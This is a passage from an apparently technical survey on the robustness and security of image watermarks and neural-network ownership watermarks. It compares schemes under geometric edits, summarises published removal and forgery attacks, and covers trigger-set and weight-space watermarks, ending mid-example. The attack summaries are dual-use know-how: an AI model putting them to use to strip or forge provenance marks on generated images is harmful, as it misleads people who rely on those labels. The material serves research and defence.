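The following table collects results for individual transformations from the tests discussed so far. The rows are alphabetical, not ranked, because the tests differed in images, payloads and visual quality. Comparisons are meaningful only between rows with the same source and measure. The figures for Fernandez and colleagues were measured without SyncSeal. An empty cell is not evidence of success or failure.

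| Scheme | Source and measure | Mild resizing | Cropping | Small rotation | 30° rotation | Flip | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIAL | Qiu and colleagues, bit accuracy | | 98.4% (20% kept) | | 99.5% (angles up to 45°) | | |
| Chunky Seal | Petrov and colleagues, bit accuracy | | 93.7% (half the area) | 97.1% (5°) | 50.6% | | |
| CIN | Fernandez and colleagues, bit accuracy | | 50% (setting 0.5) | | 49% | 51% | 50% |
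| DFT-Circle, DWSF, MaskWM | Abud and colleagues, verbal finding | | | | Better than most | | |
| DWSF | Guo and colleagues, bit accuracy | 99.8% | | | 98.2% (angles up to 30°) | | |
| Gaussian Shading | Qian and colleagues, bit accuracy | | | 57% (5°) | 50% | | |
| InvisMark | *Pixel Seal*, bit accuracy | | 94% (with darkening and compression) | | | | |
| MBRS | Fernandez and colleagues, bit accuracy | | 50% (setting 0.5) | | 50% | 50% | 50% |
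| MBRS | Petrov and colleagues, bit accuracy | | 49.8% (half the area) | 50.0% (5°) | 49.6% | | |
| Pixel Seal | Abud and colleagues, verbal finding | | | | Partly survives | | |
| Pixel Seal | Kazempourradi and colleagues, bit accuracy | Survives | 82.6% (half of each side) | | | | |
| Pixel Seal | *Pixel Seal*, bit accuracy | | 91% (with darkening and compression) | | | | |
| Stable Signature | Fernandez and colleagues, verbal finding | | | | | Can fail | |
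| Tree-Ring | Fernandez and colleagues, detection at 1% false positives | | 1% (setting 0.5) | | 0% | 90% | 2% |
| TrustMark | Fernandez and colleagues, bit accuracy | | 53% (setting 0.5) | | 50% | 100% | 51% |
| TrustMark | Petrov and colleagues, bit accuracy | | 54.8% (half the area) | 65.3% (5°) | 50.1% | | |
| TrustMark-Q | Kazempourradi and colleagues, bit accuracy | Survives | 51.0% (half of each side) | | | | |
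| TrustMark-Q | Kazempourradi and colleagues, exact message, verbal finding | | | Fails (5°) | | | Often survives |
| Video Seal | Petrov and colleagues, bit accuracy | | 81.4% (half the area) | 99.1% (5°) | 50.8% | | |
| Video Seal | Kazempourradi and colleagues, bit accuracy | Survives | 50.3% (half of each side) | | | | |
| WAM | Fernandez and colleagues, bit accuracy | | 99% (setting 0.5) | | 50% | 99% | 68% |
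| WAM | Kazempourradi and colleagues, bit accuracy | Survives | 96.4% (half of each side) | | | | |

Success with one geometric change does not guarantee success with another. WAM, for example, withstood crops and flips but not a 30-degree rotation.

Differences in severity probably explain some apparent contradictions between sources. TrustMark often survived the perspective change used by Kazempourradi and colleagues but not the one used by Fernandez and colleagues. Video Seal recovered 81 percent of its bits when a crop kept half the area, but only 50 percent in another test, where the crop kept a quarter.

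## Does robustness hold against an attacker who knows the scheme?

A robust watermark survives ordinary processing by people who don't care about it, while a secure one resists an attacker who wants to remove it or to forge it by making an unmarked image look marked. A watermark that survives 99 percent of random edits is robust, but it is not secure if an attacker can easily find one of the edits it doesn't survive. Forgery can do as much harm as removal. If a company uses its watermark to label images as AI-generated, a forger could discredit a real photograph by adding the watermark to it.

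### What an attacker may know

Attackers differ in how much they know about the detector:

- With no knowledge, an attacker can only edit the image and hope. Compression, rotation and redrawing by a generative model all belong here.
- With yes-or-no answers, for example from a public checking service, an attacker can learn which altered copies still count as watermarked.
- With the full detector, an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the result instead of guessing.
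- With the key, an attacker can read and write the watermark just as the owner does.

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, only the key should need to stay secret, because programs leak, employees change jobs and researchers publish their methods. An owner can also replace a leaked key more easily than a leaked network, which takes days to retrain.

A watermark key is harder to protect than a cryptographic key, which has to be exactly right to work. The watermark detector has to tolerate damage, so a key that is close to the right one may still work. Bas and Furon, in *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes*, therefore measure an effective key length, based on the probability of guessing any key that works as well as the original. If one guess in a million works, the effective length is about 20 bits, regardless of the key's actual length. For the two schemes they studied, they concluded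 that security does not conflict with robustness.

*Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026) argues that a watermark's carrier, the pattern or directions that hold the message, must be secret even if the message is encrypted. Gaussian Shading encrypts its bits but writes them into the noise using a public method. By the paper's measure, an attacker needs only one watermarked image to mount an attack on it.

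### The case for putting security first

Designers of older watermarks could not make one pattern withstand every geometric change. In *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, Gesny and Giboulot accept that neural schemes made real progress on this problem simply by including all the transformations in training, but they argue that this robustness came with security weaknesses. If a scheme has no key, anyone who obtains its networks can read, write and erase the watermark. Neural networks are also easy to mislead with small, calculated changes.

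Tarhini, Noirault and colleagues, in *Neural Watermarking*, tested this kind of attack on WAM, which has no key and whose patterns are regular enough for an attacker to estimate. With access to the embedder, they cut detection from 100 percent to 25 percent of images while keeping PSNR above 35 decibels. With only one watermarked image and no access to the system, they cut it to 20 percent at about the same quality. The single-image attack assumed that every image carried the same message, as would happen if a company labeled all its output the same way.

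Their forgeries were even more successful. WAM's extractor accepted every one, and the forged images had a PSNR of about 46 decibels, compared with 37 for images that WAM had marked. Tarhini and colleagues attribute this to combining robustness and localization without a secret. A network trained to make its watermark readable everywhere may learn a repeating pattern if training doesn't also reward hiding it.

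According to *Position* (2026), a paper on watermarks for 3D scenes, some researchers consider a key unnecessary if the owner keeps the detector private. They argue that nobody else can then run the detector, and that the owner avoids the work of creating, distributing and replacing keys. *Position* criticizes this as "security by obscurity". Someone could leak the weights, and an attacker who can query the detector often enough may be able to build an approximate copy.

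This disagreement is partly about who will run the detector. A company that checks images only on its own servers can keep the detector's weights secret for a long time. If newspapers, platforms and courts all need to check images themselves, the detector will be hard to keep private.

### Broken-Arrows against two neural schemes

In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot compared Video Seal and TrustMark with Broken-Arrows, a keyed zero-bit scheme from 2008. Broken-Arrows uses a wavelet transform, which separates an image's details by size and position. It then projects 60,492 of the resulting coefficients onto a secret set of directions to get a vector of 128 numbers. The embedder pushes this vector toward the nearest of 50 secret axes, and the detector reports a watermark if the vector lies inside a cone around any of them.

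These cones can be wide because a random vector in 128 dimensions is almost always close to perpendicular to any given axis. To keep the total false-positive rate at one in a million, each of the 50 cones may contain one unmarked image in 50 million, which allows an angle of about 62 degrees on either side of the axis.

Gesny and Giboulot gave the neural schemes the same kind of detector, with the extractor's raw outputs as the vector and the expected message as the axis. They marked 200 photographs at a PSNR of 42 decibels and counted an attack as successful if the watermark no longer passed the one-in-a-million threshold. They then measured how much each attack had changed the image, also in PSNR. A higher PSNR means that a smaller change was enough.

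| What the attacker had | Result |
|---|---|
| Full detector, plus the key for Broken-Arrows | The neural watermarks fell to changes near 60 dB, Broken-Arrows only near 40 dB |
| Yes-or-no answers, up to 2,000 queries | The neural watermarks fell to changes nearly 15 dB smaller |
| A substitute for the detector's judgment | Broken-Arrows was safest if the attack had to stay above 35 dB; Video Seal was safer if more damage was acceptable |
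| No feedback | All three needed damage of 30 dB or worse; Video Seal was slightly ahead of Broken-Arrows |

A change of 60 decibels is equivalent to altering about one pixel value in fifteen by a single brightness level, and it is an eighth as strong as the watermark it defeats. A change of 40 decibels is ten times larger and slightly stronger than the watermark. The true gap between the schemes could be wider, because Gesny and Giboulot calculated the best possible attack on Broken-Arrows but used a limited search against the neural schemes.

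The attacker had the secret key, so secrecy cannot explain the result in the first row. A more likely explanation is how sensitive each extractor is to small changes in the pixels. Gesny and Giboulot later estimated this sensitivity as a Lipschitz constant. It is 1 for Broken-Arrows, whose wavelet transform preserves distances, about 120 for TrustMark, 595 for Video Seal and 1,079 for Pixel Seal. These constants are only a rough guide because they also depend on the scale of each extractor's outputs. TrustMark was the weakest scheme overall in the comparison, despite having the lowest constant of the three neural schemes.

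Video Seal did better than Broken-Arrows when the attacker had little information and could damage the image more. Some of these attacks pass the image through a compressing network, which filters out the medium-sized detail that carries part of the Broken-Arrows signal. Gesny and Giboulot think moving the signal to coarser detail would help but would also make the watermark more visible.

The comparison left out geometric transformations, although Gesny and Giboulot acknowledge that modern schemes typically handle them. This omission favors Broken-Arrows, because its wavelet coefficients are tied to particular positions and a rotation should displace them, just as it displaces the blocks of other schemes. Adding SyncSeal might solve that problem, but SyncSeal is a pair of neural networks with no key. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Broken-Arrows would still be more secure if it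 were made to withstand rotation.

### A key inside a neural scheme

Gesny and Giboulot propose SNW (Secure Neural Watermarking), which adds a key to a network like Pixel Seal's. The embedder accepts any direction in a space of 768 dimensions, and the extractor tries to recover that direction from the image. The key is a secret rotation of this space. (It has nothing to do with rotating the picture.)

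In a two-dimensional example, the bits +1, +1 correspond to an arrow at 45 degrees. The key is a rotation of 100 degrees, so the embedder writes an arrow at 145 degrees. The owner rotates it back by 100 degrees and reads +1, +1. Someone without the key reads the signs of the rotated arrow's coordinates and gets −1, +1.

An attacker might try to deduce the key from many watermarked images. Gesny and Giboulot consider principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. If the message fills all 768 dimensions, the data vary equally in every direction, so this analysis reveals nothing. The proof covers only this kind of statistic. In the two-dimensional example, the four possible messages give arrows at 55, 145, 235 and 325 degrees. Their spread is the same in every direction, but the pattern is visibly rotated. Gesny and Giboulot do not test whether an attacker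 could detect such a pattern in 768 dimensions.

Shorter messages are harder to protect. With L dimensions and M bits, the probability of reading a bit correctly is

p = Φ(a × √(L / M) × ρ / √(1 − ρ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ρ is the agreement between the written and recovered directions, and a² is the share of the watermark's energy that carries the message. Hiding the key from principal component analysis requires a² = M / L, with random noise making up the rest. A 256-bit message could then use only a third of the energy. At ρ = 0.8, the error rate would be about 9 percent, compared with 1 percent if the message used all the energy. Hiding the key therefore makes this design somewhat less robust, unless the message is as long as the space allows.

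Gesny and Giboulot tested the full-length version on 1,000 photographs, with every watermark at 48 decibels. The next table gives the expected capacity in bits.

| Change | SNW | Pixel Seal | Video Seal | TrustMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 686 | 241 | 225 | 61 |
| Resizing to half | 684 | 240 | 224 | 61 |
| Horizontal flip | 638 | 241 | 222 | 61 |
| Rotation, 90° | 487 | 221 | 210 | 1 |
| Crop, 70% | 436 | 216 | 100 | 2 |
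| Crop, 50% | 102 | 144 | 5 | 1 |

SNW therefore learned to survive geometric changes despite the key, although Pixel Seal did better on the tightest crop. The only rotation tested was 90 degrees, so SNW's performance at 5 or 30 degrees is unknown.

An early version of SNW was open to a simple forgery. When an attacker transferred the watermark from one image to another, about 87 of its 678 bits of capacity carried over. Further training reduced this to 0.2 bits without lowering the capacity on untouched images.

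The key protects the message's location in the 768-dimensional space but gives the extractor network no added protection. Gesny and Giboulot call the first problem watermarking security and the second adversarial robustness, which they leave outside the scope of their work. Their sensitivity estimates include Pixel Seal but not SNW, whose architecture is almost the same as Pixel Seal's. An attacker with the full extractor might be able to erase the watermark even without being able to find the key.

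The tests did cover removal by attackers who have neither the key nor the detector. After the stronger setting of WMForger, which had defeated nearly every scheme in WARP, SNW kept 107 bits of capacity and Pixel Seal kept 72. The heaviest regeneration attack left less than one bit in each of the four schemes.

### Patterns tied to one image

An attacker may also hold originals along with their watermarked copies, as a customer of a watermarking service would, and can compare the two to see exactly what the embedder added. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ResGuard*, found that many embedders add similar patterns to every image, so an attacker can use what they learn from one image against others. A different pattern for each image would prevent this.

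HiDDeN, MBRS, CIN, RoSteALS and InvisMark were retrained and tested on 5,000 photographs from COCO. An attacker with a single pair reduced average bit accuracy from almost 100 to 59.9 percent, and the damage to the images was hard to see. All five schemes could read nearly every bit after ordinary random noise, but this robustness did not protect them from a disturbance that imitated the watermark.

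ResGuard changes only the training. It adds a loss that compares patterns by cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns of the same shape and 0 for unrelated ones:

loss = −ln [e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + e^(d/τ))]

Here s is the similarity between the patterns for one photograph with two different messages, and d is the similarity between the patterns for two photographs with the same message. Wang and colleagues set τ to 0.1. With s at 0.9, the loss is 0.69 when d is also 0.9 and less than 0.01 when d is 0.4. Training therefore pushes the embedder to make the pattern's shape depend more on the photograph than on the message. ResGuard also adds a noise layer that disturbs each training image with a pattern taken from another image.

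With both additions, average bit accuracy under the attack rose to 99.8 percent, and visual quality hardly changed. Either addition alone gave 95 to 98 percent.

Using a different message in each image also helps. When Wang and colleagues did this without ResGuard, the same attacker reduced average accuracy only to 74 percent. Accuracy for MBRS, which carries 256 bits, was also 74 percent, well above the 65 percent needed for detection at a false-positive rate of one in a million. With a shared message, accuracy for MBRS was 59 percent, too low for detection. Collecting more pairs strengthened the attack when images shared a message but weakened it when each image had its own.

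Wang and colleagues tested ResGuard against the same attack that its noise layer imitates during training, and did not try an attacker who knows about ResGuard and adapts to it. They also left geometric distortions out of both training and testing. These could matter more for a pattern that depends on the photograph. Yeh and colleagues describe older watermarks that also try to defeat attackers who estimate the pattern, by combining the owner's information with a fingerprint of the image. If an extractor has to recompute this fingerprint after a crop, the fingerprint must survive the crop as well.

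### When the attacker chooses the transformation

*Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) points out that attackers can easily produce many altered copies by changing a geometric transformation's settings, without knowing anything about the network. For several schemes they would not need to search for a setting, since a 30-degree rotation is enough to defeat them.

A 30-degree tilt, however, is easy to notice and spoils most photographs. A transformation too slight to notice that still defeats the extractor is a greater danger, and the published averages cannot rule one out. If a scheme survives 95 percent of small rotations and crops, an attacker with yes-or-no answers may need only a few attempts to find one that it doesn't survive. The attacker also has only eight numbers to choose for a perspective change, compared with more than three million when altering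 the individual pixels of a 1,024 by 1,024 color image.

Gowal and colleagues contrast ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over random transformations, with secure training, which would minimize the error under the worst change an attacker could find for each image. They call the second problem "largely unsolved". Their tests at the most severe preset settings did not include a search for these worst-case changes.

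In the studies of informed attackers described above, the attacker could not choose a rotation or crop. Gesny and Giboulot's comparison with Broken-Arrows uses PSNR to measure the damage an attack does, and a one-pixel shift that nobody would notice can score worse on PSNR than the change that erased the Broken-Arrows watermark. The comparison would need a different measure of damage to include rotations or crops.

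A suitable test could set limits that viewers find acceptable, such as rotations of up to 3 degrees and crops of up to 5 percent. For each image, a program would then search for a combination within those limits that defeats the extractor. The test would measure the share of images whose watermark survives every attempt. Researchers could run it with and without synchronization to see whether realignment prevents the attacker from finding a successful transformation or only changes which ones succeed, to those the alignment network fails to correct.

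### The exposure of an alignment signal

A synchronization signal has to be easy to find so that the extractor can use it to undo an unknown transformation, but this also makes it a possible target. An attacker who erased the signal would leave the main watermark in place but unprotected against rotation. Forging the signal could make the extractor correct a transformation that never happened.

SyncSeal's code is public, and Fernandez and colleagues describe no key for it. Their results for ordinary edits do not show how well it would work against an attacker who has its networks and tries to make them produce wrong outputs.

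WMAR's alignment layer is probably vulnerable, though the evidence is indirect. Jovanović and colleagues built it on WAM, which Tarhini and colleagues could erase and forge, and the key that protects WMAR's token watermark does not protect the alignment layer. Tarhini and colleagues did not attack the layer itself, and their single-image attack assumes one message throughout, while WMAR uses four. But they found that WAM's ability to hold several messages did not prevent removal.

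Erasing the alignment signal does not defeat a scheme if the picture has not moved, because the main extractor can still read the watermark without realignment. The owner could guard against a forged signal by reading each image both with and without realignment and accepting either result, which would require only a slightly stricter threshold. An attacker would then have to both disable the alignment signal and move the picture. A keyed alignment signal would offer more protection, provided that the extractor could still find it without a long search.

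### Watermarks already in use

Researchers have attacked at least one watermark in commercial software. Tarhini and colleagues cite work by Jan Butora and Patrick Bas on a keyless pattern that Adobe's photo-developing software adds to images. Butora and Bas could estimate the pattern, remove it and insert it into other images.

Google's public account of SynthID, by Gowal and colleagues, discusses security in more detail than most. It covers removal, forgery, theft of the model, extraction of secret keys and tampering with the payload. Their defenses include training against some attacks, limiting the number of queries, and tying each pattern to its image, as ResGuard does. To counter forgery, they also suggest comparing a suspect image with stored fingerprints of images that Google's generators made. They regard perfect security as impossible and aim to make attacks by outsiders too expensive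 at scale. They give lower priority to protecting against someone who has the full model, because Google keeps it private.

Gesny and Giboulot say this is the only account of a modern post-hoc scheme that discusses watermarking security. They object that it treats secret keys, misleading inputs and stolen models as one problem when each needs a different defense.

Gowal and colleagues report attacking their own system and using the results to guide development, but the main text of *SynthID-Image* gives no success rates for those attacks. The high detection rates under geometric changes were measured using preset transformations on SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners. They are weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who chooses the transformation, or of the robustness of the version that marks Google's own images.

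Google can update its decoder when someone discovers a new attack, but it cannot change watermarks in images that people have already downloaded. Gowal and colleagues therefore prioritize weaknesses that only a change to the encoder can fix, such as watermark patterns that are too similar.

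## Watermarks that identify a network through its inputs or outputs

When a rival offers a suspected copy of a network only as an online service, the owner has to prove the copying from the network's outputs. Reordering the copy's neurons does not change these outputs, but resizing or rotating the input or output images can change the evidence considerably.

### Training a network on prearranged answers

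To watermark a classifier, the owner adds the trigger set and its prearranged labels to the ordinary training data. The triggers may be abstract pictures, images from an unrelated subject, or ordinary photographs with added noise or a pasted word. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) describes sets of 200 triggers that either all share one label or are divided among several.

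Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking*, pasted a 5-by-5-pixel square into the bottom-right corner of 1 percent of their training images and gave those images one fixed label. The trained network classified 79.5 percent of ordinary images correctly, about the same as an unmarked one, and assigned that label to 90.4 percent of images with the square.

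A dishonest claimant could search for inputs that already produce unusual outputs from a rival's network and present them as triggers. Owners can avoid this suspicion by fixing their triggers in advance. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026), a secret key generates both the inputs and their random labels, so the owner can reproduce them from the key. In *FIT-Print* (2025), the owner instead registers the test with a third party, which records the date.

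*FIT-Print* describes a fingerprint, not a watermark, because the owner leaves the network unchanged and instead adjusts a set of images until the network's outputs for them encode a chosen 256-bit picture. In the paper's tests, five older fingerprinting methods wrongly identified between 4 and 40 percent of unrelated networks as copies, while the two versions of *FIT-Print* identified none.

### How many answers must match

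The owner sends the triggers to the suspect network and counts the prearranged answers. If the labels are random and the classifier has c classes, an unrelated network matches each label with probability 1/c. The probability of at least k matches among n triggers is then

P = Σ C(n, i) × (1/c)^i × (1 − 1/c)^(n − i), summed from i = k to n

With two classes, this is the coin-flip formula for image watermarks. More classes make each match less likely by chance, so the owner needs fewer of them. For 100 triggers and a false-positive rate of one in a million, the formula gives these thresholds:

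| Classes | Matches needed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 74 |
| 10 | 28 |
| 100 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 5 |

The formula fails if all triggers share one label, since an unrelated network may treat similar triggers alike and get many of them "right" together. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, therefore measured how often unmarked networks match by accident. They made 100 trigger sets of 100 inputs for each scheme and tried them on 30 unmarked networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in 10 classes, and on 20 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They set the thresholds for a false-positive rate of 5 percent:

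| Triggers | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract images, random labels | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| Images with a pasted pattern, one label | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| Images with added noise, one label | 48.7% | 2.3% |
| Images altered to mislead a classifier, true labels | 53.3% | 71.6% |

For random labels on CIFAR-10, the measured threshold agrees with the formula, which requires 16 matches at the 5 percent level. Noise triggers need three times as many. The last kind needs the most because its prearranged answers are the true ones, which any good classifier may give. But the lowest ImageNet thresholds look too lenient. At a threshold of 0.7 percent, a single match out of 100 is enough, and with random labels about one in ten unrelated networks would reach that by chance.

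### When the suspect transforms every query

Whoever runs a stolen copy of the network can resize or warp every image before the network receives it, so they do not need to know which images are triggers.

Slightly warping the input images may barely reduce a classifier's ordinary accuracy. A classifier learns to recognize cats from thousands of photographs that show them in different positions and sizes, so a slightly warped cat usually still resembles something it was trained on. It learns the prearranged answers to trigger images from far fewer examples, and those answers often contradict the image's content. If every trigger in training had the same size and orientation, the network was never trained to give the same answer to a warped version.

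CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so a 10-degree rotation moves Huang and colleagues' corner square only about three pixels, but that is enough to push almost half of it out of the frame. A flip moves the square intact to the opposite corner. A photographed object near the center barely moves under the rotation and remains recognizable after the flip.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-tuning Is Not Enough*, found that someone who controlled a copy but knew nothing about its triggers could defeat every kind of trigger set they tested, while losing only a few percentage points of ordinary accuracy. Their proposed defense, like that of HiDDeN and its successors, is for the owner to train on transformed triggers as well. The next table gives the matches out of 100 on CIFAR-10 when the suspect transforms every input, by what the owner included in training.

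| Triggers | No transformations | Shear | Rotation | The suspect's own mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly perturbed images | 43 | 90 | 85 | 100 |
| Images with a patch | 9 | 84 | 23 | 100 |
| Images with a pasted word | 11 | 58 | 15 | 100 |
| Unrelated images | 6 | 81 | 73 | 99 |

Training on shear helped against a mixture the owner had not used, but training on rotation helped little with patches and words. Guo and colleagues required 60 matches for the perturbed images and 20 for the others. After training on rotation, the pasted word still failed and the patch narrowly passed, although an unrelated network would reach 20 matches about once in 500 tries even with random labels. The near-perfect results in the last column depend on the owner knowing the suspect's transformations in advance. Guo and colleagues leave open how well the defense would work against someone who adapts to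 it.

Input transformations did less damage in the 2021 study by Lukas and colleagues, which tested eleven schemes, most of them based on triggers, against a large collection of removal methods. Every scheme failed against at least one attack, but no single attack from the earlier literature removed every watermark. Changing the inputs often lowered the number of matches without removing the watermark, while training a new network on the copy's answers was the most effective approach overall. The study doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues' finding about warping, because the only geometric change it made to the inputs was a flip. The other input transformations included blur, noise and JPEG compression.

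### A background as the trigger

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Free Fine-tuning*, tried to make the trigger itself harder to disturb. Their trigger is the background of a photograph, which covers much more of the image than a patch does. They also leave the owner's classifier unchanged. A small separate network learns to recognize the chosen backgrounds, and the system adds its output to the classifier's:

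combined score = α × score from the small network + score from the classifier

Here α sets the small network's influence. This network should contribute almost nothing for ordinary photographs. Average accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 64.3 to 64.2 percent when the backgrounds were picked from a collection to suit each object.

Wang and colleagues tested the triggers on six classifiers. After rotations of up to 20 degrees, 71 to 88 percent of the answers still matched, but after scaling with a setting of 0.7, only 35 to 45 percent did. The researchers concede that the scheme is sensitive to rotation and scaling and suggest including both in training.

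An older scheme that pastes a word into the image showed the opposite pattern. It matched less than 14.3 percent of the time after a 20-degree rotation but 91.3 percent after scaling. Wang and colleagues say the rate was higher after scaling because it magnified the word. Shrinking the image to 0.7 scale would not do that, so the test may have cropped the image and enlarged what was left. That would also explain the background's poor result, since cropping removes the edges of an image.

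Even a match rate of 35 percent could be convincing evidence. Unmarked classifiers gave the prearranged answers to at most 0.1 percent of these triggers, and by the formula above, 5 matches out of 100 are enough with 1,000 classes. The owner of a classifier with many classes can therefore identify a copy that no longer gives most of the prearranged answers, provided that the owner sets the threshold based on how often unmarked networks give them.

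### What newer schemes test

The main tests of recent trigger schemes change the copied network rather than its inputs. Huang and colleagues, for example, study pruning, which removes neurons that may hold the watermark.

In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) address the case where someone without access to a network's weights copies it by training a new network on its answers. The copier never sends the triggers to the original, so the new network may never learn the prearranged answers. Yang and colleagues build each trigger from four ordinary images, shrunk and placed side by side. These triggers share most of their features with the normal training data, so a copy that learns the normal task tends to learn the watermark as well.

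In one CIFAR-10 test by Yang and colleagues, a copy made using the original network's full probabilities gave the planned answer to 98.8 percent of the collage triggers and 43.8 percent of the abstract pictures. When the copier received only the winning labels, these figures fell to 74.7 and 25.2 percent. All four exceed the 20 percent they require, and unmarked networks matched none of their triggers. The collages might also tolerate resizing better than artificial patterns do, because their content is ordinary, but a tight crop would remove whole pictures from them.

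In *SEW*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim for a watermark that responds only to the exact trigger pattern. Attackers who can change a network's weights may reconstruct a pattern close to the secret one and use it to remove the watermark. The owner therefore trains the network to give images with the exact pattern a prearranged label and images with a noisy version of it their true labels. This training protected the watermark against six removal methods.

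The two defenses may conflict. Guo and colleagues train the network to accept altered triggers, while Qiu and colleagues train it to reject them. A slightly rotated trigger is also inexact, so training the network to reject inexact triggers could make the watermark more fragile to warped inputs. An owner could try to combine the defenses by training the network to accept rotated and resized triggers but reject noisy ones. Testing such a network against both kinds of attack would show whether an attacker can reconstruct one of the accepted versions.

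### Marks that a copy learns from outputs

Box-free watermarks, such as Stable Signature's, are embedded in every image a network produces. *Box-Free Model Watermarks Are Prone to Black-Box Removal Attacks* (2024) describes a common arrangement in which a second network adds an invisible logo to each finished image. An extractor then recovers the logo from marked images and returns a blank picture for unmarked ones.

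Such a mark can also reveal a copied network. Suppose a company sells a service that removes rain from photographs, and a rival trains a new network on thousands of rainy photographs paired with the service's cleaned versions. If every cleaned version contains the same faint logo in the same place, the new network can reduce its training error by adding the logo too.

Cropping and rotation can interfere with the watermark before the rival trains the copy or after the copy produces images. If someone transforms the copy's finished images, the mark is still present but displaced, and the owner can try the remedies for ordinary image watermarks, including synchronization. If the rival transforms the training pairs, the copy may never learn the mark, in which case its outputs contain no mark to recover by realignment.

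Random cropping, rotation and resizing are standard ways of getting more out of a training set, so a rival might use them without suspecting a watermark. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Structure Consistency for Deep Model Watermarking*, explain why they destroy a fixed mark. Let bᵢ be a clean output, δ the mark and Tᵢ the random transformation of pair i. If Tᵢ acts linearly, as interpolation does, the copy trains on

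Tᵢ(bᵢ + δ) = Tᵢ(bᵢ) + Tᵢ(δ)

Applying the same transformation to every pair would do no harm, because Tᵢ(δ) would be the same each time. If the transformation differs from pair to pair, the copy cannot predict Tᵢ(δ) from the input.

A network that minimizes squared error learns the average of whatever it can't predict. If the mark is always the repeating pattern +1, +1, −1, −1, its average is the pattern itself. But if random crops shift the pattern by zero, one, two or three pixels equally often, each position receives +1 and −1 equally often, so the average is zero everywhere and the copy learns no mark. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues had no success when they repeated a pattern across the whole image.

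### Tying the mark to the picture's structure

Zhang and colleagues attach a color to structures in the picture, such as edges or, in portraits, the eyes. Edges remain edges when the image is rotated, and the copy can predict from the rainy photograph where the edges of the cleaned one will be, so the color is no longer random given the copy's input. A uniform tint would also survive every crop and rotation, but the extractor could then learn to output that tint for any image, marked or not.

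The owner converts a message into a color. With steps of 20 brightness levels in each of the three color channels, there are about 2,000 possible colors, or 11 bits. An edge-finding program marks the edges in a photograph, the system fills them with the color, and an embedder hides this colored drawing in the photograph. To read the message, an extractor recovers the drawing and a program averages the color along the edges. The watermarked photographs had a PSNR of 37.9 decibels.

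During training, a noise layer applies flips, rotations, crops and resizing. Zhang and colleagues add these one at a time, because starting with all of them caused visible color shifts. They then train their own copy of the network and continue training the extractor on the copy's outputs, so that the extractor learns to recognize inherited marks.

The tests of the scheme used further copies of the rain-removal network, trained with random rotations of up to 30 degrees, random crops and resizing. A reading counted as successful if every color channel was within 10 levels of the right value. The older fixed mark was judged by its original measure, which is less strict.

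| Copy trained with random transformations | Fixed mark | Edge mark |
|---|---|---|
| Four network designs | 0% | 95–99% |
| Five of six training losses | 0% | 96–99% |
| The sixth loss, which compares network features instead of pixels | 0% | 57% |
| All of these, if the extractor never trained on a copy's outputs | 0% | 0–2% |

Neither scheme gave false alarms. When the rival used no random transformations, the fixed mark was at least as reliable as the edge mark, which supports the idea that the transformations caused its failure.

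The last row matters most for judging the remedy. Tying the mark to edges was not enough, since the extractor also had to be trained on a mark inherited by a copy of the network. That copy did not need the same design or loss as the rival's copy, but both performed the same task. The tests covered rotations of only up to 30 degrees, so they do not show what happens at larger angles, even though the embedder and extractor had been trained on rotations of up to 90 degrees.

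Training on unmarked data also weakens the mark a copy inherits. When half of the copy's training pairs were unmarked and came from elsewhere, the success rate fell to 68 percent. Further training on an equal amount of clean data left the rate at 78 percent. A rival who had a separate collection of unmarked images and used a training method that discouraged marked-looking outputs reduced it to 43 percent, but the copy's image quality fell from 32.3 to 28.9 decibels. With no false alarms, an owner who can request many outputs could still use a 43 percent success rate to argue that the network was copied. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) also notes that adapting a model to new uses can weaken an inherited mark.

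### Networks that output vectors

Some services return embeddings instead of labels or images. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, and similar inputs get vectors that are close together. Customers use embeddings for search and classification. An owner can watermark an embedding network by training it to return embeddings near a secret target vector whenever an input contains a trigger.

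Here the rotation acts on the answer itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection*, consider a rival who changes every vector e to

e′ = αRe + d

where R is a rotation, α a scale and d a shift. Suppose the secret target is (1, 0) and the copy answers a trigger with exactly that vector. If the rival rotates all vectors by 90 degrees, the owner receives (0, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0 to the target instead of 1. The angles and distances between the copy's own vectors remain the same, so a classifier built on them can work as well as before. Only a shift might disturb some customers, because it changes angles measured from the origin.

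The proposed remedy resembles synchronization, but it aligns clouds of points instead of images. The owner sends the same ordinary inputs to both networks, treats each network's outputs as a cloud, aligns the two clouds and measures how closely they match. This needs no trigger and no change to the original network. However, a close match is evidence of copying only if independently trained networks match less closely, so the owner has to set the threshold using unrelated networks, preferably ones trained on similar data for the same task.

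## Watermarks in the weights under scaling, permutation, rotation and interpolation

An owner who obtains a suspected copy of a network, for example through a court order, can look for a watermark in its weights. But the copier can rearrange and rescale those weights without changing what the network does. This moves the watermark away from where the owner reads it, as rotating an image does, but without any loss of quality.

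### Different weights that compute the same function

Consider a small network with two inputs and two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds the products and applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the two results:

y = 3 × ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂) + 2 × ReLU(5x₁ − x₂)

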